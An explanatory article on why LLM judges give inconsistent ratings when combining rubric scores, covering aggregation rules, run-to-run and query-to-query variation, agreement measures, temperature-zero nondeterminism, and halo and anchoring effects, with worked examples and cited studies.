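# Why LLM judges give inconsistent ratings when they combine rubric scores

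## How does a language model judge turn several scores into one rating?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to rate or compare the outputs of other models or people. Developers use these judges to rank models on benchmarks, monitor products and supply the reward signal in training, largely because human raters are slow and expensive. An ordinary program can grade a task that has one checkable answer. A summary or a medical explanation is harder to grade because it can be strong on one quality and weak on another. So the developer usually gives the judge a rubric, which sets out the criteria, scales and rules to apply.

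Each criterion in a rubric names one quality, such as correctness. A criterion score is the judge's score or pass/fail verdict on that quality, and the overall rating is the single score or preference meant to summarise the criterion scores. Many rubrics also give each criterion a weight, a number that sets how much it should count. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for this kind of grading, uses a distinction from educational testing between holistic and analytic rubrics. A holistic rubric calls for one score over all the criteria together, while an analytic rubric calls for a separate score on each.

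Take an analytic rubric with four criteria, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and two answers to the same question:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Clarity | 0.1 | 5 | 3 |
| Tone | 0.1 | 5 | 3 |
| **Weighted rating** | | **2.9** | **3.8** |

Answer A is a pleasure to read but gets a lot wrong. Answer B is plainer and more reliable. B wins comfortably with these weights, but an unweighted average would put A ahead.

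### From rubric to rating

The process has four steps, even when a single call to the model runs them together.

First the judge reads the rubric, along with the question, the answer and sometimes a reference answer. Whether the rubric applies to every question or only to one task, its wording leaves room for interpretation. "Complete" might mean that the answer covers what the user asked, or everything a specialist would want to add.

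The judge then scores each criterion. The score may be a pass or fail, a level on an ordered scale, or an unordered category such as "too short" or "too long". Evaluators also have to decide how much of the rubric the judge sees at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares per-criterion judgments, where the judge sees one criterion at a time, with whole-rubric judgments, where it reads the entire rubric and still returns one verdict per criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework makes a separate call for each criterion by default, to reduce the risk that the judge's impression of one quality affects its score for another.

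The third step combines the scores, and it needs an aggregation rule, meaning a rule that turns criterion scores into an overall rating. The usual one is a weighted average. If *s* stands for a score and *w* for its weight, then

overall rating = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

In the example the weights add up to 1, so the division changes nothing. Another possible rule is a gate, which caps or vetoes the overall rating when one criterion fails, so a dangerous answer cannot get a high rating by being polite. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubrics as training rewards, treats the criteria and the aggregation as two separate choices. The distinction matters because two evaluators can agree on every criterion and every score and still disagree about which answer is better.

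The last step converts the result to the reporting scale. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) calls this step the readout. It covers rounding, rescaling and the treatment of ties, and it can lose information. On a whole-number scale, for example, 2.6 and 3.4 both become 3. When the output is a preference between two answers, the readout also sets how close two scores must be to count as a tie.

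Chen and colleagues argue that many systems tell the judge what to assess without stating how to combine the scores. They say that writing the rule into the prompt does not fully solve this, because the model still has to follow the rule internally and may skip a condition or apply a cap at the wrong point.

### Four ways of combining the scores

In the simplest arrangement, the judge sees all the criteria and gives one overall rating. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gave two small judge models a rubric with five headings, from correctness to writing constraints, and had them return one whole number from 0 to 100. Because the judges don't score each criterion separately, a reader can't recompute a rating to see how the judge reached it.

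A judge can instead score each criterion and then give its own overall rating. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used this format to find unclear clauses in rubrics. Each judge gave a pass, fail or "not applicable" verdict on every sub-criterion, then a short rationale, then an overall score. This format gives a more detailed record, but the overall score is another judgment, not a calculation, unless the prompt states a rule for combining the verdicts and the judge follows it.

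The third way is for the judge to score each criterion and for ordinary code to combine the scores using a stated rule. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, human annotators set a weight for each requirement of a task beforehand, and the judge marks each requirement as pass or fail. Code then adds up the weights of the requirements that passed and divides by the total weight for that task. The framework of Rao and Callison-Burch also allows negative weights, which deduct points for faults, and then limits the result to between 0 and 1.

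The usual names for these two approaches come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In explicit aggregation, code computes the overall rating from recorded criterion scores by a stated rule. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the criteria and produces the overall rating itself. In the paper's implicit version, the judge makes a single overall judgment. A judge that lists criterion scores and then writes its own total is also aggregating implicitly, since no fixed rule connects the scores to the total.

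A panel of models can also produce the rating. *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025) describes three ways to do this: a weighted average of the models' scores, a majority vote, or a discussion. The first two are explicit rules that can be applied across judges as well as criteria, whereas discussion lets the judges respond to each other. In the design that *Beyond Consensus* (2026) examines, one model plays a strict judge and another a lenient one. Both first score the text alone. In each later round, each judge sees the other's previous score and reasons, then revises or keeps its own score. Code then averages the two final scores, which are already a product of the exchange. The judges still have to decide, separately or together, how to weigh correctness against tone.

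### Two senses of "negotiation"

People sometimes call the less rule-bound of these arrangements "rubric negotiation". This is not an established term in research on LLM judges, and in education it already means something else. *Meeting the Promise of Negotiation* (Cirio, 2019) uses "negotiated rubric" for a scoring guide that a teacher and students write together. They negotiate which criteria to include before grading begins.

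A negotiated rating is one that an LLM judge reaches by weighing criteria against each other with no fixed rule. This weighing can happen in two places.

Negotiation can happen inside one judge. Without the weights in the example, the rubric no longer settles which answer is better, since B leads on correctness and completeness while A leads on clarity and tone. A judge that still names a winner has supplied the missing trade-off. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent value completion when the judge does not declare the premise it has added. The paper applies the label to the unsupported verdict and makes no claim about the model's internal reasoning or intent. "Negotiation" is likewise a metaphor for how the output relates to the rubric.

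Negotiation can also happen among several judges, when they read each other's scores and arguments and revise their own. The word applies more literally here because the judges have an exchange, recorded in a transcript. A panel that only votes or averages its scores does not negotiate in this sense, even if its members disagree widely.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

Complaints that a judge is "inconsistent" run together three problems that have different causes and probably different cures.

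*Run-to-run variation* means that the same judge gives different ratings to the same input. For example, it might give answer B 3.8 on Monday and 3.1 on Tuesday, even though the prompt, settings and model haven't changed. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, call the opposite quality self-reliability, or how consistently a judge agrees with itself over repeated runs under the same prompt and settings.

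*Query-to-query variation* is a change in how the judge scores or combines criteria from one query to another, so that equal ratings do not mean equal quality. Some products vary the criteria by design. For example, AWS's *Rubric Based Judge*, an evaluation model for Amazon's SageMaker platform, generates new criteria and weights for each prompt. This is often sensible, because a poem and a tax question call for different standards, but it becomes a problem when someone compares or averages the two ratings. Gunjal and colleagues write that dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable across prompts with different rubrics, whereas Chen and colleagues hold that scores are comparable only under the same compiled rubric and task settings. The stricter position seems right, because division puts every score between 0 and 1 but does not make 0.7 on an easy checklist equivalent to 0.7 on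 a demanding one.

The remaining kind of inconsistency is a mismatch between the overall rating and the criterion scores. Suppose the judge is given the weights, scores answer B 4, 4, 3 and 3, and then gives it an overall 2. This is inconsistent even if the judge gives the same 2 on every run. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure for this called schematic adherence, the extent to which a judge's criterion scores explain its overall verdicts. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes the calculation, which uses many answers to fit two formulas that predict the overall verdict from the criterion scores. One is a weighted sum, and the other adds squares and products of the scores. Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in the verdicts explained by the better-fitting formula, so a value of 1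 means that formula explains all of it.

High schematic adherence shows that a formula with fixed weights explains the judge's ratings, but not that those weights match the rubric's. The fit chooses the weights that best match the ratings, so a judge that ignored the rubric and always counted all four criteria equally would still reach 1. To find out whether the judge used the right formula, one has to compare the fitted, or effective, weights (the influence each criterion actually has) with the stated, or nominal, weights (the importance the rubric assigns to each criterion).

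These three problems are different from disagreement with human raters. A judge can avoid all three and still be wrong. If it mistakes a false statement in answer B for a true one, it will give the answer a 4 for correctness, which is too high. The 3.8 still follows from the rubric scores, and the judge will repeat the same error next time.

### Measuring stability and agreement

For numerical ratings, the simplest measure of run-to-run variation is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of the ratings from their average. If three runs give 4, 4 and 4, the standard deviation is 0, and if they give 3, 4 and 5, it is about 0.8. Tiwari also reports exact consistency, the share of answers that get the same rating in every run.

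Preferences can't be averaged, so *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses a flip rate, the share of repeated runs that do not support the most common verdict. If 43 of 50 runs prefer B, 5 prefer A and 2 call a tie, the flip rate is 7 out of 50, or 14 percent. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) defines a *position* flip rate, the share of comparisons in which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. This measures sensitivity to order, which can be high even if the judge always gives the same verdict when the order stays the same.

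Researchers usually start comparing a model's ratings with people's by calculating a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only rank order. Kendall's tau is based on how often both raters put a pair of answers in the same order. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses Kendall's tau because models and people tend to use the same scale differently.

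Correlation cannot detect a constant offset. A judge that marks every answer one point below the human score correlates perfectly with the human scores but never matches them. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore also reports the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between judge and human. Averaging over many answers hides a lot of disagreement about each one. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) found that three judges agreed almost perfectly on the ranking of 32 models, with a correlation of 0.99, while their scores for individual outputs correlated at only 0.72.

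These measures can reveal a judge that is consistent but wrong. One of Tiwari's judges, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3 percent of 300 answers. However, its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters and were about 23 points too high on the 100-point scale. It is a small, old model, and all the answers came from an even weaker one, so these figures are a poor guide to current frontier judges. The pattern also appeared in two judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both had self-agreement above 0.95 on repeated runs, but their choices departed from an even split between first and second position by more than 10 percentage points. Agreement among different judges is no better a proxy for agreement with humans. When Han and Kim had a model rewrite the most contested clauses of a rubric for news summaries,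 five judges agreed with each other more, but their agreement with expert raters did not detectably change.

Raw percent agreement also includes matches that happen by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of two raters who each assign one label 95 percent of the time. If they label at random, both will pick the common label in about 90.25 percent of cases and the rare one in 0.25 percent, so they should agree about 90.5 percent of the time. Observed agreement of 90 percent would therefore be slightly worse than chance.

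Chance-corrected measures remove this effect. Cohen's kappa is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where "observed" is the raw agreement and "expected" is the agreement that chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons with human verdicts, Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85 percent raw agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to more than two raters or runs, handles missing ratings, and on an ordered scale can treat a three-point gap as worse than a one-point gap. By convention, researchers consider an alpha of 0.8 or more good agreement.

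## How much do ratings vary between runs and between queries?

Most of the older judges score below 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight models three times each on identical inputs, with random sampling on. When the models labeled summaries from the SummaC benchmark as consistent or inconsistent with their sources, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. Their verdicts on chatbot answers from MT-Bench were less repeatable, with alphas of 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of the MT-Bench comparisons.

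Stability also depends on the criterion. When the same models scored summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 gave fairly stable scores for coherence and factual consistency, but all three models gave unstable scores for fluency. The fluency result may be partly due to how alpha measures agreement, since it corrects for chance and drops when nearly every summary gets the same score.

In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five commercial models (two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google) score real answers from a company chatbot on relevance, accuracy and completeness, each from 0 to 1. Every scoring was repeated ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, with 0 as the least random. Completeness scores varied most, which is unsurprising because the term is so open to interpretation.

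Single overall ratings are no more consistent. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate answers to 5,000 prompts on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, ten times each at temperature 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating in 70 to 80 percent of runs, while the least consistent did so in only 40 to 50 percent.

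### Newer judges

Judges from late 2026 repeat their verdicts more often than that. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent 972 comparisons twice to each of five current models and two older ones. Of these, 439 used open-ended requests, from code to role play. The other 533 used questions with a definite answer, and both candidate responses reached it, but one did so less clearly. The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

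| Judge | Open-ended | Definite answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.4% | 98.5% |

GPT-4o was more consistent on the open-ended requests than two of the 2026 models, so newer judges aren't necessarily more repeatable. A judge's choice between two answers can also stay the same when its numerical scores would have changed.

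How much numerical scores vary depends heavily on the task. In *ScienceArena* (2026), a benchmark built from science olympiads, six judges scored the same answers three times, with exact agreement on 90 to 97 percent of items. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests factual questions answered with lists, the open-weight judge GPT-OSS-120B gave 86 to 90 percent of answers the same score in all five runs at temperature 0.7.

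*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports much lower agreement when a judge scored attempts to convert images of tables into text. The judge scored each of 312 outputs three times and gave the same score every time for 68.6 percent of them. The scores were meant to identify the best of eight attempts at each table, but the top-scoring attempt, or group of tied attempts, was the same in all three runs for only 16 of 39 tables.

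### Most of the noise comes from a minority of queries

Many verdicts hardly ever change between runs and a few are close to a coin toss, but an average flip rate hides this difference. Yagubyan had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. The flip rate, or the share of runs that differed from the most common verdict (A, B or a tie), averaged 13.6 percent, but the medians for the two judges were only 4 and 6 percent. Each judge had eight questions (28 percent) with a flip rate above 20 percent, while one judge had eight questions with no flips and the other had ten. On the worst question, the flip rate was 56 percent, so the most common verdict won only 44 percent of the runs.

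Yagubyan also splits the questions by flip rate into 14 easy ones, which average 2.9 percent, and 15 hard ones, which average 23.6 percent. The hard questions therefore produced about 90 percent of all the flips. Because the split is based on the flip rates themselves, it shows how uneven the noise was but doesn't explain it. The easy group consisted mostly of knowledge, role-play and extraction tasks, and the hard group mostly of coding, writing and reasoning.

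Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality and shuffled their order between runs. Both choices probably raise the numbers, and because of the shuffling, some flips may be reactions to position rather than pure chance.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Ayyagari kept the order fixed, set the temperature to 0 and ran four judges ten times on standard benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5 percent of comparisons. For the other 12.5 percent, any two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time, which is 4.9 percent across all comparisons.

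The other judges ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. The judges differed in how many comparisons had any disagreement between runs. On those comparisons, every judge's runs disagreed at a similar rate, 34 to 40 percent.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Yagubyan's. Ayyagari measures the share of *pairs* of runs that disagree, whereas Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of single runs that give the less common verdict. If a judge picks the less common of two verdicts with probability *p*, Yagubyan's rate is *p* and Ayyagari's is 2*p*(1 − *p*). A rate of 20 percent on Yagubyan's measure is therefore 32 percent on Ayyagari's.

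Close answers and missing information are both likely reasons for a query's unstable ratings. Ayyagari's judges saw MT-Bench's follow-up questions, such as "revise your previous answer", without the earlier exchange. Gemini's scores on these questions had about twice the spread of its scores on opening questions (a standard deviation of 0.21 against 0.11). In a more extreme case from Lau's data, Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 1 gave most chatbot answers a steady 1 for accuracy but switched between 0 and 1 on a few. The switching looks more like two incompatible readings of the same answer than small random error.

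Stability also depends on the judge. On Yagubyan's two ethics questions, GPT-4o mini never flipped, while GPT-4.1 mini had a flip rate of 27 percent. Two questions is a small sample, but the contrast is a reason to measure each judge's stability on the queries it will be used on.

Averages can also hide contradictions within a single run. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. The average violation rate was only 0.8 to 4.1 percent, yet 33 to 67 percent of source documents had at least one cycle. The second figure includes documents with only one cycle, so it does not mean that most comparisons for those documents were unreliable.

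### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same rating

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Lower temperatures make the software pick the most likely tokens more often. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same input should give the same text every time.

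Ratings from hosted models can still vary at temperature 0. In Yagubyan's test, temperature 0 cut GPT-4o mini's flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 percent, but GPT-4.1 mini's only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent. One question still had a flip rate of 50 percent. Lau found that temperature 0 nearly eliminated the variation for Gemini, clearly reduced it for the two OpenAI models and barely changed it for the two Claude models. Claude Haiku's completeness scores varied more at 0 than at 1.

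The usual explanation for differences between runs is partly that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider processes many users' requests together, and the mix can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Some models also send each token through a few of many sub-networks, and the choice can depend on which other requests arrive at the same time. Requests may also run on different hardware.

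Differences in the last digits usually don't matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks first, and all the later text depends on that token. If a judge writes an explanation before its score, the two runs have more text in which to diverge. Ayyagari takes these mechanisms from earlier work and treats them as hypotheses, since the experiment measured only their possible effects.

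Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draw, doesn't eliminate the variation either. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o mini at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and its scores still varied. Some newer models don't let users choose the temperature. Three of the judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested accept no temperature setting, and GPT-5.6 Luna ran at an enforced temperature of 1 in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*.

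Even when temperature 0 makes ratings fully repeatable, it hides the judge's uncertainty without resolving it. A judge that puts 55 percent of its probability on a score of 3 and 45 percent on a 4 will print 3 every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that switching off sampling slightly lowered accuracy against human labels on SummaC, from 59.1 to 58.4 percent for Llama, from 69.8 to 69.3 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4 to 79.2 for Qwen3. They conclude that switching it off hurts performance, but each drop is no larger than one standard deviation of the single-run results, so a safer reading is that it didn't help.

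### From criterion noise to the overall rating

The size of the error in an overall rating depends on the errors in the criterion scores, their weights and whether they move together. Suppose that code computes the rating *S* as a weighted average, with weights *w* that add up to 1. If each criterion score misses its own long-run average by some amount *d* in a given run, the rating misses by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ. Squaring that sum and averaging over many runs gives the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

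Var(S) = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢwⱼ covᵢⱼ

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of criterion *i*, and covᵢⱼ is the covariance of criteria *i* and *j*. The covariance is positive when the two scores tend to be too high together or too low together across runs, and zero when their errors are unrelated.

Suppose the scores on the four criteria from the earlier example, with weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, each have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the second sum is zero and the standard deviation of the rating is 0.5 × √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.30. With four equal weights it is 0.5 × √(4 × 0.0625) = 0.25. If all four scores rise and fall together by the same amount, perhaps because of a halo effect, the rating moves by that amount whatever the weights.

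| Errors across criteria | Stated weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Partly shared (correlation 0.5) | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Fully shared | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An error of 0.5 is somewhat high for an average criterion. *EduPanel* (2026) had models score teaching videos from 1 to 5 in three passes. The average standard deviation across passes was about 0.13 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.25 for a GPT model, whose least stable criterion reached 0.39. Halving the assumed error halves every figure in the table. An error of 0.5 is quite possible on a contested query, since a score that alternates evenly between 3 and 4 has that standard deviation.

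A developer can also use the formula to see which criterion would be most useful to score more accurately. If the errors are independent and the weights are as stated, correctness accounts for 69 percent of the variance. Halving its error would reduce the standard deviation of the rating from 0.30 to 0.21, while halving the error on tone would leave it at about 0.30.

Equal weights give the lowest variance when errors are independent and of the same size. A developer who chose the aggregation rule by repeatability alone would therefore use the plain average, which puts the less reliable answer A ahead of B by 3.75 to 3.5.

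In this case, the stated weights rank the answers more reliably than equal weights do, even though their scores are noisier, because the gap between the answers is wider (0.9 points against 0.25). If both answers have independent, bell-shaped errors of the assumed size, B beats A in about 98 percent of runs under the stated weights, while A beats B in about 76 percent under equal weights. Equal weights also measure something different from what the rubric specifies.

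### When the rule changes between runs

So far we have held the aggregation rule fixed, but a judge that aggregates implicitly might change it between runs. Suppose the judge gives answer A the same criterion scores every time (2, 3, 5 and 5), but uses the stated weights in half its runs, which gives a rating of 2.9, and a plain average in the other half, which gives 3.75. The change of rule alone gives the rating a standard deviation of about 0.43, half the gap between the two values.

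Rounding to a whole number turns answer A's ratings into 3 and 4, so a gap of 0.85 becomes a full point. Answer B's ratings of 3.8 and 3.5 both round to 4 under the usual convention, which hides the effect of the change of rule. If the judge uses the same rule for both answers in any one run, someone who sees only the whole numbers will find B ahead half the time and a tie the other half. In the unrounded ratings, A wins whenever the judge takes the plain average.

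If the criterion scores also vary, with independent errors of 0.5, the variance of A's rating has two parts. The first is the average of the variances under the two rules, (0.09 + 0.0625) / 2, or about 0.076. The second comes from switching between the rules and equals 0.425², or about 0.181. Together they give a standard deviation of 0.51, and the switching accounts for 70 percent of the variance. Under these assumptions, making the criterion scores more precise would reduce only the smaller part of the variance.

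The even split between rules is made up for the example, and most repeated-run studies make it hard to tell how often real judges switch. Girrbach and colleagues collected a single overall rating, while Lau collected criterion scores but no overall rating. An evaluator needs both from every run to separate changes in the criterion scores from changes in how the judge combines them. Applying one fixed rule to the recorded criterion scores shows how much the rating would have moved if the judge had never switched rules. Any extra movement in the judge's own rating comes from how it combined the scores.

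### What averaging over runs can remove

Averaging reduces errors that differ from run to run. If the runs are independent, averaging *n* ratings divides the standard deviation by √n. In the example, four runs would reduce the standard deviation from 0.51 to about 0.25, and sixteen would reduce it to about 0.13.

For verdicts, the equivalent is a majority vote. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a vote over three runs raised accuracy on SummaC by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over the average single run. Yagubyan measured how many runs a judge needs to reproduce its own majority verdict from 50 runs. One run matched that verdict 86.6 percent of the time, about three runs reached 90 percent, and 11 reached 95 percent. The hard questions needed 15 runs to reach 90 percent, and even 50 were not enough for 95. It makes sense to run every query a few times, then use the remaining runs on queries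 where the first results disagree.

Girrbach and colleagues avoid sampling a judge repeatedly by reading the probabilities it assigns to each score. If a judge assigns 60 percent to a score of 3 and 40 percent to a 4, its probability-weighted rating is 3.4. These ratings matched or beat ordinary 10-point ratings in most of their pairwise tests, raising average accuracy by up to five percentage points, but the method failed with Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging. The method requires access to the probabilities and a judge that prints its score immediately, because if the judge reasons first, the probabilities reflect only that one piece of reasoning.

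Benchmark totals are much steadier than individual ratings, because errors on thousands of answers largely cancel out. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, GPT-5.4 scored 10,000 outputs three times. For one system, the scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, while the average stayed between 69.3 and 69.5. The steadier average helps in comparing systems, but not in deciding whether to accept or reject an answer from a single rating.

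Rankings of closely matched models can still change between runs. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged models on Arena-Hard, its top three differed in at least 51 percent of the pairs of runs that Ayyagari compared. More runs also can't make up for too few prompts. Even after Ayyagari averaged away Gemini's run-to-run noise, six of the nine pairs of adjacent models in its ten-model Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate.

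### What more runs leave in place

Averaging ratings over many runs does not correct a faulty rule for combining scores. In the switching example, the average for answer A settles at 3.325, halfway between 2.9 and 3.75. A would get the same rating with weights of 0.375, 0.275, 0.175 and 0.175, which nobody chose. If the judge rounds each rating before the evaluator averages them, A settles at 3.5 instead. A judge that always ignores the weights will give A 3.75 in every run, so repeating the runs will make the wrong rating look reliable.

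The same applies when the judge's rule for combining scores depends on the query. A judge might always use the stated weights for medical questions and a plain average for travel questions. An answer with A's criterion scores would then get 2.9 on a medical question and 3.75 on a travel question. Rerunning either query would give the same rating each time, so reruns would not reveal the inconsistency.

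Systematic errors in the criterion scores also remain. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 judges on student essays. Nine reached a conventional reliability threshold of 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two. Their scores were still biased, in directions that differed by judge, and the paper concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Lukassen and colleagues found a similar pattern in typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Six of the eight they tested repeated more than 99.7 percent of their open-ended verdicts, yet the order of the answers biased all eight.

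Ratings can vary more between judges than between runs of the same judge. Dalerci and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to score 200 examples per task ten times, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average standard deviation across runs was between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the metric. Across three judges it was between 0.100 and 0.221, or two to four times as large. On faithfulness to a source, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score of the three on 90 percent of the examples. It tended to require explicit support in the source where Llama 3.3 70B accepted a reasonable inference, and more runs of either model would not remove that difference.

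## Do criterion scores change when criteria are judged together?

Criterion scores often change when a judge scores several criteria together. For example, a judge might give an answer 3 for correctness when it scores correctness alone, but 4 when it scores correctness, clarity and tone in a single call. The shift tends to recur on every run, so repeating the call does not reveal it.

In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "rubric interference" for changes in a criterion's score when it is judged together with other criteria. They had four open-weight models score each criterion in a separate call and then all the criteria in one call. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with pass/fail criteria, Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89 percent of criteria. Because a single changed verdict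 counts as a mismatch for the whole conversation, only 36 percent of conversations matched on every criterion. For Llama 3.1 8B, 8 percent did. These figures are rough because the test set had only 50 conversations. But when the models repeated an evaluation with the rubric unchanged, at least 98 percent of verdicts matched, so random variation explains little of the disagreement between separate and joint scoring.

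### How one criterion affects another

A halo effect occurs when a general impression of an answer pulls all its criterion scores in the same direction. For example, a judge that likes an answer's prose may also score its accuracy too high. Psychologists have described the effect in human raters since at least 1920. Feuer and colleagues found an extreme case on the benchmark Arena-Hard Auto, where a judge's scores on different criteria nearly duplicated each other.

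Anchoring is the influence of earlier scores on later ones. When a judge reaches the third criterion, its input includes its analyses of the first two. Yu and colleagues looked for signs of anchoring in Qwen3 14B's attention, the internal weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. While the model analysed the second criterion, about 17 percent of the attention they measured went to its analysis of the first. After they trained the model to resist interference, the figure fell to 5 percent. This is suggestive evidence at best, because they used only ten samples and a model can attend to text without being influenced by it.

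Judging criteria together doesn't always move their scores in the same direction. In one of their examples, an assistant fills in a blank in a sentence about business ethics and gives no source. Scored separately, the answer gets 3 out of 5 for comprehension, 3 for factual support and 4 for readability. Scored together, it gets 4, 2 and 4, whereas a halo effect would have moved comprehension and factual support in the same direction.

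The order of the criteria also affects scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rotated the criteria in prompts for scoring stories and news summaries. Position had a statistically significant effect on the score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, so the effect is widespread, but this count doesn't show whether it is large. Stureborg and colleagues had already reported anchoring from the order of attributes in 2024, according to *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025).

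Yu and colleagues also shuffled criteria on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scientific questions with seven or eight criteria per answer. After the shuffle, Qwen3 14B kept every score the same for 26 percent of answers. If each score had independently had a 98 percent chance of staying the same, about 86 percent of answers would have kept all their scores. Adding criteria from unrelated conversations, which a judge ought to ignore, was about as disruptive as shuffling.

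### The essay-scoring audit

The most careful measurement of halo in LLM judges comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*. The study was pre-registered, meaning that its hypotheses and decision rules were fixed before the data were collected. Twelve judges from four providers each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scoring every essay three times. Each time, the judge gave the essay five scores from 0 to 200 in a single call, for a total of up to 1,000. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays.

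The judges differed most in severity, or how harshly they marked overall. Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. That is about 44 points per criterion, more than one 40-point step on the exam's scale. Sonnet 4.6 also marked the same essays 133 points lower than the previous version, Sonnet 4.5. Such offsets don't affect correlation, and every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56.

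Two trained people marked each of the English essays. The human raters' averages differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while the eleven LLM judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent. Eleven judges will spread out more than two people, but after adjusting for that, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

Halo is harder to measure because good writers tend to be good at several things, so their scores should rise together even without it. The audit therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. It then correlated the parts of the scores that the model didn't predict, where a positive correlation indicates halo. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) to 0.49 (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite).

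When six cheap judges rescored 125 of the essays with one criterion per call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was not in the original registered plan and used no expensive models, so it is good evidence that separate calls can reduce halo but weaker evidence of how much they would help a frontier judge.

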